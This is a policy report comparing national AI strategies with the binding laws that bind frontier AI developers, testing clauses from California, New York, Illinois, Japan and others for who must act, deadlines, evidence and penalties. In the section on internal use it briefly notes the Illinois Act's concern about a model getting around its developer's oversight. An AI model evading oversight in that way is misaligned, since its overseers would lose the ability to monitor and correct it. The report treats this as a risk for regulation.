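# Which Values in National AI Strategies Carry Legal Obligations for Frontier AI Developers

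## AI strategies, AI laws and the companies at the frontier

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for artificial intelligence. It sets out what the government wants from the technology, what it will spend and which values it thinks AI should serve. Most scholars count Canada's 2017 strategy as the first, and China and Finland followed the same year. By the end of 2025 there were 95, according to Faveri and Bhasin's *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026).

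A much smaller group of legislatures and regulators has written binding rules for the companies that train the most capable AI models. Both the strategies and the rules use the terms safety, transparency, fairness and accountability, but a strategy normally places no legal obligations on companies.

### What a strategy contains

Faveri and Bhasin divide a strategy into goals (what the policy should achieve), approaches (the means) and principles (the standards to uphold). Much of the text in national strategies concerns money and capacity. Brazil's 2024 plan comes with R$23 billion over four years, according to the AI Policy Observatory's *all country summaries*. Singapore wants 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 makes 50 recommendations, focused on computing power, data, talent and the state's own use of AI. The American AI Action Plan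 of July 2025 lists more than 90 actions.

A national AI strategy commits at most the government that wrote it. It gives ministries tasks and sometimes budgets. It may offer companies grants, access to a public supercomputer, or advice that they can ignore. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, make the same point about the people a strategy affects: a government can allocate resources through it without giving them any right they can enforce.

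In September 2024, the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and three ways to enact them: adapting existing rules, passing framework legislation, or passing a new AI Act for the whole economy. After consulting on these proposals, it chose a National AI Plan instead in December 2025. The plan aims to keep Australians safe and provides for an AI Safety Institute and a series of reforms to existing law. As of March 2026, most of that work was still in development, and the AI Policy Observatory listed the measures in place as a voluntary safety standard and two frameworks, one for schools and one for government bodies.

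### Which documents bind whom

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. It binds everyone its text covers, including private companies, and courts enforce it. One example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Under its penalty clause, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law's copy), only the state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for a civil penalty.

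"Regulation" means different things in the United States and the European Union. In the United States it usually means a detailed rule that an agency writes under powers granted by statute. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) gives such powers to the state's Department of Financial Services. In the European Union a Regulation, such as the EU AI Act, is legislation that applies directly in every member state. China's 2023 rules on generative AI are closer to the American sense because a regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them. China's legislature had passed no general AI statute by mid-August 2026.

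An executive order is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies. It can bind companies only where the president has an existing legal power to do so. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used the 1950 Defense Production Act to require reports from developers of the largest models. A later president can easily revoke an order, as President Trump did with that one in January 2025. He then issued Executive Order 14179, which called for a new plan centred on American leadership and fewer barriers to AI development.

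Technical standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, where experts agree on how to carry out a task such as managing the risks of an AI system. Standards are not legally binding on their own, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is likewise voluntary. They matter more when a law relies on them. The EU expects providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for sensitive uses like biometric identification, to rely on technical standards for practical ways of complying with the AI Act. These standards were late, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites the delay as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It moves the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

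A code of practice sets out more specific measures for one industry. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. A company may follow it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, but those duties apply even if it does not follow the code. Not all codes are voluntary, and Australian authorities can enforce industry codes under the Online Safety Act 2021.

The last category is the company pledge. Leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and several companies publish safety frameworks that describe how they assess and limit severe risks from their own models. No regulator can enforce such a promise merely because a company made it. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the state's emergency office (Cal OES), reproduces the California legislature's reasoning that the major developers had already adopted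 frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Under SB 53, large developers therefore still write their own frameworks, but the state can now sue for a penalty if they fail to comply with them.

### Hard law and soft law

Lawyers sort these documents into two broad classes, hard law and soft law. Hard law means binding rules that a court or regulator can enforce. Soft law means principles, guidance and pledges that set expectations but can't be directly enforced. *Global Trends in AI Governance*, a World Bank paper (Appaya and Ng, 2024), classes international principles, national ethics frameworks and technical standards as soft law. It lists companies' own ethical codes separately, as "industry self-governance", although those codes are just as unenforceable and a broader definition of soft law includes them.

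Appaya and Ng divide hard law on AI into new laws that cover AI across the economy, narrower laws for one sector or technology, and existing laws that apply to AI even if they don't mention it, such as data protection, anti-discrimination and competition law. Frontier developers are therefore subject to many laws even where no AI-specific statute applies to them.

Governments have reason to prefer soft law, which is easy to produce and revise. The British government kept its 2023 AI principles out of statute so that it could respond quickly as the technology changed. According to Appaya and Ng, however, soft law tends to state general principles without specifying who has which rights and responsibilities. Hard law specifies more of these, but it takes longer to write and can be out of date before it takes effect.

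A policy's level of detail does not determine whether it is binding. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework describes concrete practices for internal governance and human involvement, but no company has to adopt them. Japan's AI Promotion Act is a statute, but it contains no fines or criminal penalties for private companies. Under it, the government can only request information, issue guidance and publicly disclose noncompliance. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude from the Japanese case that statutory status and coercive enforcement are different features.

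A document can also move between the classes. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the Illinois Act), the state's emergency agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that are at least roughly as strict as the Act's rules. A developer may then declare that it will comply with the Act by meeting one of them. If it chooses a guidance document, failing to meet that guidance then violates the Act, even if the guidance was not binding before.

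### The companies and what governments try to govern

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. McKay, in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind as the sort of company that the Californian law covers. In mid-2026, independent assessors placed the best systems from China's DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Alibaba three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models. Each law defines the group in its own way, mostly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

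The group is small because training at this scale is expensive. Many more organisations build on existing models. A start-up or a ministry can connect its own application to one without training a large model itself, so a flaw in one model can appear in many products. This is a large part of the case for rules aimed at developers. Other AI rules apply when a system is used, for example when an employer screens applicants or a hospital diagnoses patients with it. The EU AI Act covers both development and use, and a company's duties under it depend on the kind of system and the company's role. The text of California's law in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding by the state legislature that models from smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

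Governments try to regulate the training, testing, internal use and release of frontier AI models. The Illinois Act addresses all four, so it is a convenient guide.

Training a frontier model makes a company a frontier developer under the Act, and computing power used for later fine-tuning counts towards the training total. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a statement with the state identifying the company, its main owners and a contact person. In its safety framework, the developer must describe how it tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters produced by training, because a thief who copies them has in effect copied the model.

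Internal use is the least obvious item. A company can use a model internally for months before any customer sees it, and rules that begin at release would miss that period. Illinois requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. The Act specifically mentions the danger of a model getting around the company's oversight. Release, which the Act calls deployment, means making a model available to a third party, except when it is shared mainly for research, development or evaluation.

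### The values and the OECD AI Principles

Much of the language about values in the strategies matches the AI Principles adopted in May 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. The G20 group of large economies endorsed principles drawn from them a month later. Under the OECD principles, AI should serve inclusive growth and well-being, respect human-centred values and fairness, be transparent and explainable, and be robust, secure and safe, and those who build and run it should be accountable. A second part advises governments to invest in research, skills and infrastructure, which is roughly what the spending half of a national strategy covers. The OECD revised the wording in 2024 but kept the structure, and the principles remain soft law, meaning they are not legally binding.

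Britain's five principles of 2023 closely resemble the OECD's. They are safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Only the fifth looks new, and the OECD's transparency principle already included part of it, the ability to challenge an AI system's output. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights covers safety, discrimination, privacy and notice, and adds access to a human alternative. South Korea's ethics standards emphasise human dignity and public benefit. The EU AI Act's stated aims include "human-centric and trustworthy AI".

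Some of this similarity reflects the direct influence of the OECD principles. Appaya and Ng cite a 2023 OECD review which found that countries had tried to turn the principles into policy through ethics frameworks, standards work and, in some cases, proposals for binding law. Some of the similarity probably comes from shared earlier sources, since Japan's government published its own human-centred principles two months before the OECD did.

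### The binding instruments

Most of the binding rules for frontier developers come from seven instruments. Three are American state laws, because the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. California's was the first, and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives the dates it was signed and took effect. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 while objecting that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had already agreed changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the resulting amendments, which brought the law closer to California's. The two laws now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports,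 according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and a new office inside New York's financial regulator will oversee the RAISE Act. Illinois built on both laws, as Dougherty reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the July 2026 amendment left the duties for those models in place. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT administers the AI Basic Act, which combines support for industry with duties on developers and users of AI. Japan's AI Promotion Act created an AI Strategic Headquarters in the Cabinet, headed by the prime minister.

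| Instrument | Date | Status in December 2026 | Authority in charge | Source for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Entered into force 1 August 2024; amended July 2026 | Applies in stages; duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 | AI Office for general-purpose models; mainly national authorities for other AI systems | European Union; Prabhakar and colleagues |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues | DLA Piper |
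| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Illinois Act | Signed 6 July 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit duties from 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | Illinois General Assembly; Dougherty |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Enacted January 2025 | In force since 22 January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT | Prabhakar and colleagues |
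| AI Promotion Act (Japan) | Promulgated 4 June 2025 | Fully in force since 1 September 2025 | AI Strategic Headquarters | Prabhakar and colleagues |
| Generative AI measures (China) | Issued 2023 | In force | Cyberspace Administration of China | Prabhakar and colleagues |

China's entry is the hardest to fit in one row because a developer that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public may have to comply with several sets of rules at once. The 2023 measures operate alongside 2022 rules on synthetic media, labelling requirements that took effect in September 2025, and AI provisions that the legislature added to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026.

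## How to tell an obligation from an aspiration

A statute can include provisions that don't oblige a company to do anything. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models. For incidents involving their less powerful models, the same section encourages reporting but explicitly makes it optional.

Sorting promises from duties therefore means going through the texts clause by clause. A value commitment is a statement, in a strategy or a law, that AI should serve a value such as safety or fairness. An operational obligation is a rule whose text answers five questions:

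1. Who must act?
2. What must they do?
3. What triggers the duty, and how soon must they act?
4. What evidence reaches someone outside the company, such as a regulator, an auditor or the public?
5. What follows if they fail?

Many clauses have some parts of a legal obligation but lack others, such as a deadline or a penalty. Each gap weakens the duty in a different way, so it helps to name the missing part instead of just calling the clause soft.

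### Where the questions come from

Most of the list comes from political science. *A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995) proposed a syntax for the rules, norms and habits that structure life in groups. A full statement has an actor, a word such as "must" or "may", an action, the conditions under which it applies, and an "or else", the sanction for not complying. *IG Parser* (2025), which describes software for coding texts this way, gives the example that drivers must stop at the line when the light is red. That statement has every part except the "or else", which has to come from elsewhere in traffic law.

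A statement's type depends on which parts it contains. "Developers publish a safety framework before they release a model" is a shared strategy, which describes what people in that position do. Adding "must" makes it a norm, and also adding "or else the state can sue them" makes it a rule. Safety frameworks went through roughly these stages, from voluntary publication to the Seoul pledges to California's penalty.

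The word "must" appears in norms as well as rules, so finding it in a statute does little to show whether a provision is an obligation. The *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020), a later revision of the scheme, treats the "or else" as a separate statement nested inside the main one, with its own actor, action and conditions. A penalty clause can therefore cover fewer companies than the duty it backs, which matters in California.

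The other source, *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), is about treaties and measures how law-like an arrangement is on three dimensions. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the actor. Precision means that the rule defines the required conduct unambiguously. Delegation means that third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rule. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests was binding and quite precise but delegated almost no authority. America's Sherman Antitrust Act is vague, but it is still hard law because courts have had the authority to work out what it prohibits.

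Precision is also different from strictness. If drivers on a road normally drive at 50 miles per hour, a "drive slowly" sign may slow them more than a 55-mile-per-hour limit would. Abbott and colleagues credit the example to the legal philosopher Fred Schauer.

The grammar has no component for evidence, but the list includes a question about it because of delegation. An agency with authority to apply a rule can't enforce it against a breach it doesn't know about. This is a bigger problem with AI developers than with drivers, because a police officer can see a car run a red light, but an agency can't see a company's test results unless something makes the company hand them over.

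The two papers disagree about whether an obligation needs a sanction. Abbott and colleagues avoid defining law by coercive enforcement because almost no international institution would qualify. A binding treaty with no penalty still scores high on their obligation dimension, while Crawford and Ostrom would call a "must" with no "or else" only a norm. The five-question test follows Crawford and Ostrom because a national legislature has courts and can attach a penalty whenever it wants, so leaving one out is a choice that a comparison should record.

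### A principle from Japan's AI strategy

Japan's government adopted its AI Basic Plan in December 2025. The OECD's Policy Navigator, an online catalogue of national AI policies, lists the plan's three principles, including "Promoting innovation while mitigating risks".

The phrase is only a value commitment. It has no subject, so it might be addressed to ministries, developers, users or all of them. Mitigating risks is an action of sorts, but without a list of risks or a threshold for unacceptable risk, nobody could tell whether a developer had done it. There is also no trigger or deadline, no requirement for companies to demonstrate compliance, and no consequence if the risks stay the same.

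A passage can describe a concrete action without obliging developers to do anything. In June 2026 the government released a draft revision of the plan, prompted partly by the risk of cyberattacks using advanced models. According to the Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, the draft includes closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers against misuse. This is a recognisable activity, but the government is the actor, and a developer that declined to cooperate would not breach the plan.

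### Japan's AI Promotion Act

The statute behind the plan, Japan's AI Promotion Act, is harder to classify. Parliament approved it on 28 May 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. Most of the Act's 28 articles concern what the state will do, such as supporting research, sharing computing facilities and training specialists. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* describes many of them as guidelines for national and local government, but says the Act will probably apply to foreign companies too.

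Article 7 of the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), in Japanese Law Translation's official English version, sets out the responsibilities of anyone who develops or provides products using AI, or who uses AI in business. That includes both OpenAI and a bakery that answers customers with a chatbot. These businesses are to "endeavor" to become more efficient through AI, which encourages them to adopt the technology and has nothing to do with safety. They also "must cooperate" with measures that national and local governments take under the Act, but the article doesn't specify the measures, any deadline or what cooperation would consist of.

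The Act gives the government a few ways to approach a company:

- **Information requests.** Under Article 25, the AI Strategic Headquarters can ask private parties for "necessary cooperation" when it finds this particularly necessary. A lawyer might argue that a developer who ignored the request had breached Article 7. The argument wouldn't get the government far, because the Act attaches no consequence to the breach.
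- **Guidance.** Article 13 has the government write guidelines, and Article 16 has it study cases where AI has infringed people's rights and then issue guidance and advice. Both are duties of the state. A company can read the advice and carry on as before.
- **Public disclosure.** Prabhakar and colleagues include disclosure of noncompliance among the government's powers. No clause in the English text grants it expressly. The likeliest basis is Article 16, under which the government can provide information and take "other necessary measures".

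Bad publicity is a weak legal consequence, since the Act contains no fines and no procedure for deciding that a company has failed to cooperate. Article 7 is therefore a norm in Crawford and Ostrom's terms, even though it is in a statute. Bad publicity might well worry a consumer brand more than a small fine would.

It is binding but imprecise, and it delegates little authority. Abbott and colleagues, who use these three dimensions to measure legalization, put the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in the same class. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added the precise rules the convention lacked.

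Japan may be on a similar path. On 27 November 2026, a government panel outlined a bill that would oblige providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks and introduce penalties, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), a Jiji Press report. The government had not yet submitted the bill to parliament.

Under the proposed changes to Japan's AI law, penalties would come last. An earlier draft, which 日本時事新聞 (a Japanese news site) described on 12 November, began with a duty to take safety measures, followed by reports to the state, recommendations and finally orders backed by penalties. A week later, the same site's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026) reported that penalties would apply only to companies that ignored a reporting duty or an order, and that foreign companies would be covered. A developer would therefore be penalized for poor safeguards only after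 disobeying a government order to improve them. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) gives a maximum fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000) and up to a year in prison for individuals, though those figures could easily change before a vote.

### California's incident-reporting clause

SB 53's reporting clause is much more specific. The actor is a frontier developer, and the action is to report any critical safety incident, as defined in the Act, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The trigger is discovery of the incident, and the deadline is 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

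The report itself is the evidence an outsider receives. The Office's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The Office must review the reports developers submit. The public will see much less, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office's annual summaries, due from January 2027, will be anonymous.

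A failure to report can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that penalty applies only to a *large* frontier developer, one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have the same 15 days to report, but the clause provides no civil penalty if it missed the deadline. The duty is therefore a rule for large developers and closer to a norm for the others, although the Act does protect the smaller companies' safety staff from retaliation if they report the violation to the Attorney General.

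Discovery is the weakest part of the clause, even for large companies, because the state will usually learn of an incident from the developer. A developer that looks less carefully will discover fewer incidents. Members of the public can also file reports, but few can see what happens inside a lab.

### Hard cases

South Korea's legislature passed safety duties for models above a computing threshold but left the threshold to be set by presidential decree. Until a government sets such a threshold, companies can't tell whether the duty applies to them, so the obligation is pending. It becomes operational when the decree takes effect. Some laws limit the wait, as Japan's Act did by giving the cabinet at most three months to bring its last two chapters into force. California's Office of Emergency Services can choose to designate federal reporting rules that developers can follow instead of the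 state's, but it has no deadline for deciding. A fixed starting date, such as the RAISE Act's, avoids this uncertainty.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. This is an operational obligation because all five questions have an answer. But the statute only lists ten topics on which the developer must describe its approach. One is how it sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, and the statute leaves those thresholds to the developer. A developer can also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

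This gives companies an awkward incentive to make vague promises, since these are harder to break than exact ones. Abbott and colleagues treat the strictness of a rule as separate from its legal character. Similarly, whether a company must keep a promise is a separate question from how much it has promised.

Some clauses place legal obligations on the state without constraining companies. For example, California's Department of Technology must reassess each year whether the definition of a frontier model is still right. This is a legal duty because it has a named actor and a date. It may eventually change which companies the law covers, but it requires nothing of developers in the meantime. The same is true of most of Japan's Act.

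The EU's Code of Practice makes it easier to prove compliance with the AI Act, but it fails the test for an obligation because it is voluntary. The AI Act duties it covers must be tested separately, on their own wording. Federal guidance designated under SB 53 would be different because, as in Illinois, it binds a developer that has chosen to rely on it.

### Unenforced norms

People follow many norms that nobody enforces, so an aspiration can still affect what developers do. Abbott and colleagues make this point about international declarations, which can shape what states do over time and lead to more binding agreements. AI developers' early safety frameworks are another example. In August 2026, Japan's government published draft rules urging AI companies to disclose how they collect training data. The rules are not legally binding, according to Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose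 training data to combat IP infringement*, but a company that wants good relations with the government may follow them anyway.

The reverse happens too. *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework*, a paper in Ostrom's tradition, compares formal law with "working rules", roughly the rules people actually follow. Some legal rules match the working rules, some match them only in combination with social norms, and some have no evident relation to them.

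All of this is right, and it is a reason to keep obligation and influence separate. Abbott and colleagues leave compliance out of their definition because, if a rule had to be obeyed to count as law-like, nobody could test whether law-like rules are obeyed more. The five questions identify what a company is obliged to do, and judging how it behaves requires separate evidence. A list of obligations will therefore understate the influence of governments such as Japan's and Singapore's, which rely heavily on guidance, and overstate the influence of any government that writes strict laws and never enforces them.

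Legal obligation still matters in practice because a company that follows a voluntary norm can stop without anyone's permission when a competitor pulls ahead or money runs short. Persuasion may work for years and then fail just when a government most wants the company to hold back.

### Scoring a whole country

Prabhakar and colleagues (August 2026) instead assess a country's whole portfolio of official documents as of a cutoff date, including laws, strategies, guidance and budgets. An evaluator judges the portfolio against 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and social and economic benefit. Each criterion has sub-criteria, which the evaluator scores from 1 (no provision found) to 5 (a detailed provision with a responsible actor and a procedure). If the search can't establish whether a provision exists, the evaluator leaves the sub-criterion unscored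 instead of giving it a 1.

One sub-criterion is legal force. In the paper's illustration, which covers only the named AI-specific documents, the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act score 5 and Singapore's voluntary framework scores 2. The method is broad enough to cover things that a clause-by-clause test ignores, such as whether a regulator has the staff to do its job.

Readers can learn very little about obligation from the overall score, however. By default, each category counts for a fifth of the total, enforceability is one of six criteria in its category, and legal force is one of at least four sub-criteria under enforceability. Legal force thus accounts for at most 1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4, or 1/120, of the total. The three-point gap in legal force between the EU and Singapore would separate their totals by at most 0.025 on a five-point scale. Even raising every sub-criterion under enforceability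 from 1 to 5 would add only about 0.13. Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to start with the category results, which helps, but readers still can't tell from a category average what duty a particular developer owes.

They acknowledge other limits. The scores describe written policy and don't measure whether regulators enforce it, companies comply or anyone is safer. The method gives more weight to what governments write down, so it can underrate soft law that strongly influences conduct. No group of independent evaluators has yet applied the rubric to complete portfolios, so nobody knows how closely their scores would agree.

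For frontier developers, the default scope is also a problem because it excludes subnational law. A US score using that scope would omit the California, New York and Illinois statutes.

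## Which values the strategies state, and how often law follows

Governments agree much more about which values AI should serve than about using law to secure them. The best evidence is Faveri and Bhasin's August 2026 catalogue of the contents of national AI strategies.

### What the strategies promise

Faveri and Bhasin searched all 205 UN member and non-member states for documents that dealt only with AI and covered the whole country. This excluded digital strategies with a chapter on AI and plans for a single sector such as defence. They found 95 countries with a strategy and another 30 with one in progress. They then dropped strategies they couldn't obtain or that were not in English, and counted updated strategies separately from the originals. The resulting set had 74 national strategies, plus regional ones from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries.

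They read the strategies once to list recurring themes, then again to mark each theme as present (1) or absent (0), copying the supporting passage into a spreadsheet. Spain's 2024 strategy, for instance, scored a 1 for supporting national research because it mentions training grants and new university courses in AI.

| Theme | Strategies (of 74) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 | 96% |
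| Ethical AI use | 68 | 92% |
| Building national capacity | 61 | 82% |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 | 80% |
| Human dignity; diversity and inclusion | fewer than 35 each | under half |
| Legislative and regulatory efforts | fewer than 30 | about 39% at most |
| Public consultation | fewer than 30 | about 39% at most |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security as a goal | 15 | 20% |

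The strategies' ethical commitments usually include privacy, transparency and trust, and after 2020 more strategies also mention explainability and reliability. Human rights and dignity, which imply more specific limits on how people may be treated, appear much less often.

If 68 strategies endorse ethical AI and at most 29 focus on legislation or regulation, at least 39 endorse ethical AI without that focus. By the same arithmetic, at least 45 endorse it without making human rights a goal. These figures are minimums because the published counts don't show which themes occur together.

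A strategy scores 1 for a theme if the theme is present at all, so a sentence on transparency counts as much as a chapter with a budget. A government whose strategy scores 0 for legislation may still legislate, since it may announce its bills elsewhere. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge that the 11 strategies they excluded because of language might contain different goals or principles.

Of the 74 strategies, 51 date from 2022 or earlier, before any legislature had passed a law on frontier models. The low figure for legislation may also partly reflect what governments were thinking about in 2019, the year with the most strategies in the sample.

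### How much of it is binding

The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closer to measuring legal force. Its organisers hired a local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence on laws, policies and guidelines from November 2023 to September 2025. They released the second edition on 8 July 2026 (Financial Nigeria, *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*). They report that 164 of 215 recent AI-related frameworks (76%) are non-binding (Global Center on AI Governance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*).

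The Index breaks each country's frameworks down by topic. In the Global South, 78% of these country-topic cases are non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North. Countries in the Global South now cover an average of 4.7 topics, up from 2.5 in the first edition, but most of the added coverage is non-binding. Emerging economies also accounted for more than half of the strategies newly adopted in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The number of strategies will therefore probably keep growing faster than the number of binding laws.

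Even where a framework was active, the Global Center on AI Governance found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases. Transparency and explainability was the strongest topic, with some kind of framework in 58% of countries, but only 18% of countries require the government to disclose its own AI systems.

The Index's country scores are a poor guide to the legal duties of frontier developers. Britain ranks seventh in the world, and Australia (56 out of 100), Japan (56) and the United States (53) all score higher than South Korea (48) and China (44), even though the last two have binding national rules for AI developers. The Index covers public services, workers' rights, children and the environment as well as safety, so a country can score well while barely regulating the training of frontier models.

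Soft law already dominated AI governance before the current generation of models. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University identified 634 soft-law programmes on AI published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them in the last three of those years. Governments and other public bodies created 36% of the programmes. Only about 30% publicly mention any enforcement or implementation mechanism, according to the pair's Brookings account of the project, *How soft law is used in AI governance*.

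Even that 30% overstates enforcement. *Soft law 2.0*, another account of the same project, lists the mechanisms, and many are internal to an organisation, such as staff training, a committee or a senior "champion". Third-party verification is the main one that would give outsiders evidence of whether a company's models are safe.

Counting AI laws overstates the obligations on frontier developers, because most of these laws have nothing to do with them. Stanford HAI counted 25 AI-related laws passed by the United States between 2016 and 2025, the most in the G20 and ahead of South Korea's 17, but the United States still has no federal statute on frontier models. Stanford HAI also warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

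### Five governments with few duties for developers

Britain, India, Singapore, Australia and the US federal government all endorse safe or trustworthy AI in some form, but have placed few or no binding duties specifically on frontier developers.

**United Kingdom.** The first principle in Britain's 2023 AI white paper is "safety, security and robustness". The government asked existing regulators, such as those for data protection and competition, to apply the white paper's principles in their own fields. In July 2024 a new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. No such law had followed by September 2026, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, ruled out doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*).

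Narayan argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Investment could end the shortage, and copyright law applies to copying done in Britain. Neither obstacle prevents a company from training a model in the United States and selling access to it in London, which is how most British users get frontier AI today.

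The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to develop a "new global code" on AI's benefits and risks. The G20 can't legislate, so the code would bind companies only if governments wrote it into their own law.

**India.** The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the electronics and IT ministry published in November 2025, set out seven principles. The first is "Trust is the Foundation", and another is "Innovation over Restraint". The guidelines favour voluntary measures and existing statutes, such as the Information Technology Act and the 2023 data protection law, over a separate AI act. They also give an AI Safety Institute a role in testing and research. A developer that ignored the principles would face no penalty under the guidelines, though it might break one of the existing laws.

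**Singapore.** The government's second national AI strategy, from December 2023, has the motto "AI for the Public Good". The government carries it out largely through voluntary guidance. It published a version of its Model AI Governance Framework for generative AI in 2024 and one for AI agents in January 2026, and it offers companies a testing toolkit called AI Verify.

**Australia.** One of the three goals of the National AI Plan is to "keep Australians safe". The plan's AI Safety Institute can study and test models but cannot fine developers. The mandatory guardrails that the plan replaced had not become law by late 2026.

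**United States.** In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for AI that is "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The White House issued an executive order on government procurement alongside the plan. Under it, federal agencies should buy only language models that meet the order's standards of truthfulness and neutrality, and a vendor that breaches the contract terms may have to pay for the removal of its system.

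Of the five governments' value phrases, the American one came closest to an operational obligation. It specifies who must act, what standard they must meet and what happens if they don't. But the duty comes from a contract, so a developer can avoid it by not selling to the government. The order also concerns a model's political slant more than its dangerous capabilities.

On safety, by contrast, the administration has mostly opposed legal obligations. It revoked the reporting duties in President Biden's order, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Stanford HAI, the same order tied some federal funding to whether states were willing to avoid conflicting legislation. Since then, the White House has added a voluntary Accord with leading developers, and members of Congress have proposed binding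 rules, but none of those rules had become law by early December 2026.

All five governments have nonetheless made or proposed binding AI rules for specific harms. In February 2025, Britain announced a criminal law against AI tools for generating child sexual abuse images. The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove reported intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours. Singapore banned deepfakes of election candidates in 2024, and India required labels on synthetic media in February 2026. Since March 2026, Australian online safety codes have required AI companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm content away from children.

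Each of these rules concerns an output that people can see and that often harms an identifiable victim. Safety during training is harder to legislate because the harm may not have happened yet and most of the evidence is inside the company.

### Ethics washing, first steps and existing law

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for organisations adopting ethical language to look responsible while avoiding real constraints. The term usually refers to companies, but Faveri and Bhasin apply it to governments too. They warn that strategies that use ethical language without matching commitments could erode public trust.

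Some evidence suggests that governments choose this language for effect. Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, analysed 22 European strategies, observed three drafting committees over six months and conducted three interviews. They found that drafters wrote the value language deliberately, for the public as well as for officials, and that the texts combine fear of falling behind with hope and national pride. The study did not measure whether the language persuaded readers.

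But most of those 22 strategies come from EU members, where the AI Act now binds developers. Governments can evidently use persuasive language about values and also regulate. To show that ethics language replaces law, critics need cases where a government could have passed binding rules but chose ethics language instead.

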